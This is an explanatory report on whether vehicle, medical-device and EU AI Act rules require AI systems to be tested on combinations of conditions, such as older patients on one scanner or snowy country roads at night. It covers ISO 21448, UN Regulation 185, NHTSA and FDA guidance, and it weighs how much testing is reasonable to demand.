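The model misses 60 of the 100 older patients on scanner B, even though every total passes. If the hospital replaces scanner A with another scanner B and its patients stay the same, the model will find only 70% of cases. Rules that require results for only one factor at a time would not reveal this problem in advance.

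### Rules for vehicles

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the vehicle has broken, such as when low sun blinds a camera. Developers have to look for *triggering conditions*, the circumstances in a scenario that set off a dangerous reaction, and for dangers nobody has thought of. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) explains that clause 11 requires validation in unknown scenarios, with methods such as simulation and randomized tests. It adds that both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, require developers to specify edge cases. A combination of circumstances, such as a white truck against a bright sky, can count as a triggering condition, but the standard doesn't prescribe which combinations to test. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires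 it.

The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles put the operational design domain into binding law. In their original version, they require a vehicle to recognize the limits of its domain and stop safely when it reaches them. The rules list the conditions it must recognize: rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, road markings, road category and, where relevant, the geographical area. A car that checks these one at a time would accept a snowy country road at night if its manufacturer had approved snow, country roads and darkness. The manufacturer sets the limits and could exclude that combination, but the list doesn't require it to. A broader duty to handle all "reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios" in the domain also covers combinations, though it doesn't name any.

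#### The new UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations, WP.29, approved the first global rules for automated driving. The rules set common safety requirements and a shared method for validating automated vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries whose authorities approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement. The other is a Global Technical Regulation under a separate agreement that includes the United States.

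Regulation 185 is not yet in force. According to a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months, by late January 2027.

The regulation requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the relevant paragraphs. The manufacturer must explain how its scenarios provide "reasonable coverage" of the operational design domain and its boundaries, and must state its metrics and targets. Assessors then consider evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads together. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage. Its summary that miles driven are "not evidence" goes further than the paragraphs it quotes, which accept real-world tests as one of three sources of evidence.

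None of those paragraphs mentions combinations or sets a minimum. In the driving study, four well-chosen conditions include every individual factor value, 12 include every pair, and only all 96 include every full combination. A manufacturer could report 100% coverage in each case, depending on the metric it chose. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. Much therefore depends on what an assessor considers reasonable.

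Two proposals from April 2026 would give combinations more attention. WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, wanted the guidance on the safety case to recognize dependencies between the values of different attributes, as well as between the attributes themselves (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). The engineering body SAE proposed letting assessors identify scenarios missing from a manufacturer's evidence and request tests of them (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). That would help with combinations that a manufacturer overlooked or preferred to avoid.

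Aviation has the same gap. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) reports that Europe's aviation regulator expects developers to show that their data are complete and representative, but its guidance doesn't specify how to measure either.

#### The United States

The United States voted for the UN rules, but they don't automatically become American law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country starts its own process and can notify WP.29 if it cannot incorporate the rules. (NHTSA is the federal agency for road safety.)

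The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving yet. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency began work on one in March 2026. The agency's other proposals mostly adapt old standards to cars without manual controls, for example by dropping the requirement for windscreen wipers. The law firm Sidley quotes an agenda in which NHTSA expects to identify "behavioral competencies" that will require assessment. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists an NHTSA document from October 2026 whose potential chapters include safety cases, behavioral competencies and methods of verification.

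Federal oversight currently relies heavily on what happens after deployment. Companies must report certain crashes, and between June and the end of 2025 NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving systems. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls, counts that also include driver-assistance systems. Regulators can discover this way that a system handles a particular combination of conditions poorly, but only after a crash.

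A manufacturer whose vehicle doesn't meet an existing standard can apply for an exemption. One of the four legal grounds is an "overall safety level" at least equal to that of ordinary vehicles. Overall safety is an average, so this ground doesn't require evidence on combinations of factors.

### Rules for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, recommends that manufacturers report results for relevant subgroups of patients and plan how to monitor performance after release. Whether subgroup results reveal a weak combination depends on how the manufacturer forms the subgroups. The problem in the table above would appear in results for older patients on scanner B, but not in results reported separately by age and by scanner. The guidance is still a draft, and the FDA has put the final version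 on its lower-priority list.

FDA's guidance on planned changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final. Under it, a manufacturer can describe future updates in advance, along with how it will test them. The manufacturer can then make those updates without a new application for each, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. A manufacturer could use such a plan to retrain a pneumothorax detector as X-rays with a drain but no pneumothorax become available. The tests should also cover the other three combinations of drain and pneumothorax, because retraining can make a model worse on combinations it used to handle. FDA guidance creates no legally enforceable duties, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

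American manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, and European law requires a system for monitoring devices after sale. These reports depend on someone noticing that the device contributed to the harm. If a model misses a pneumothorax and the doctor agrees with the model, the case may never be recorded as a device failure.

#### The EU AI Act

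The AI Act adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and manufacturers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Robustness includes resilience to errors and inconsistencies in the system's surroundings. Article 10 requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. An assessor could object that data with a missing combination aren't representative, but neither article explicitly requires test results for combinations of factors.

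These duties don't apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in the fields listed in Annex III, such as employment and education.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, Section A.

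Medical devices are in Section A, so the 2028 date normally applies to them, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* confirms. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* notes that some devices may also fall under Annex III and its earlier date. Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage.

Vehicles are in Section B of Annex I, so Article 15 will not start applying to them directly on either date. Instead, the EU has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

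### How much testing is it reasonable to demand?

Developers are right that they can't test everything. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (2025) describes testing demands that grow exponentially as automated vehicles become more complex and varied. Driving more miles doesn't solve the problem. According to *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the PEGASUS research project replaced impractical distance-based testing with selected scenarios.

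Delay also harms people. If human drivers have 1,000 injury crashes a year on journeys where an automated fleet would have 200, each year of waiting means 800 more injury crashes. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that the industry presents automated vehicles as a way to improve safety soon, while safety groups generally want more testing and stricter evaluation first. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) makes a narrower complaint for medical manufacturers, who wanted a single procedure under device law instead of a second set of requirements.

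Human drivers don't take a test in every combination of conditions either. An examiner who has seen someone drive competently on a dry afternoon trusts them to slow down on their first icy night, because people have long experience of how other people recombine what they know. A learned model may not recombine what it has learned in the same way, even if its average performance is excellent.

A developer could meet a demand for evidence on combinations without testing all of them. It could concentrate on those where factors are likely to interact and a failure would be serious, disclose which ones it left out, and not use the system in the most dangerous ones until it has test results.

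Under NHTSA's new exemption process, the agency first authorizes operations that match a system's current abilities, and can widen the permission later. Before widening it, the agency could require test results for each important new combination of familiar factors, although its notice includes no such requirement.
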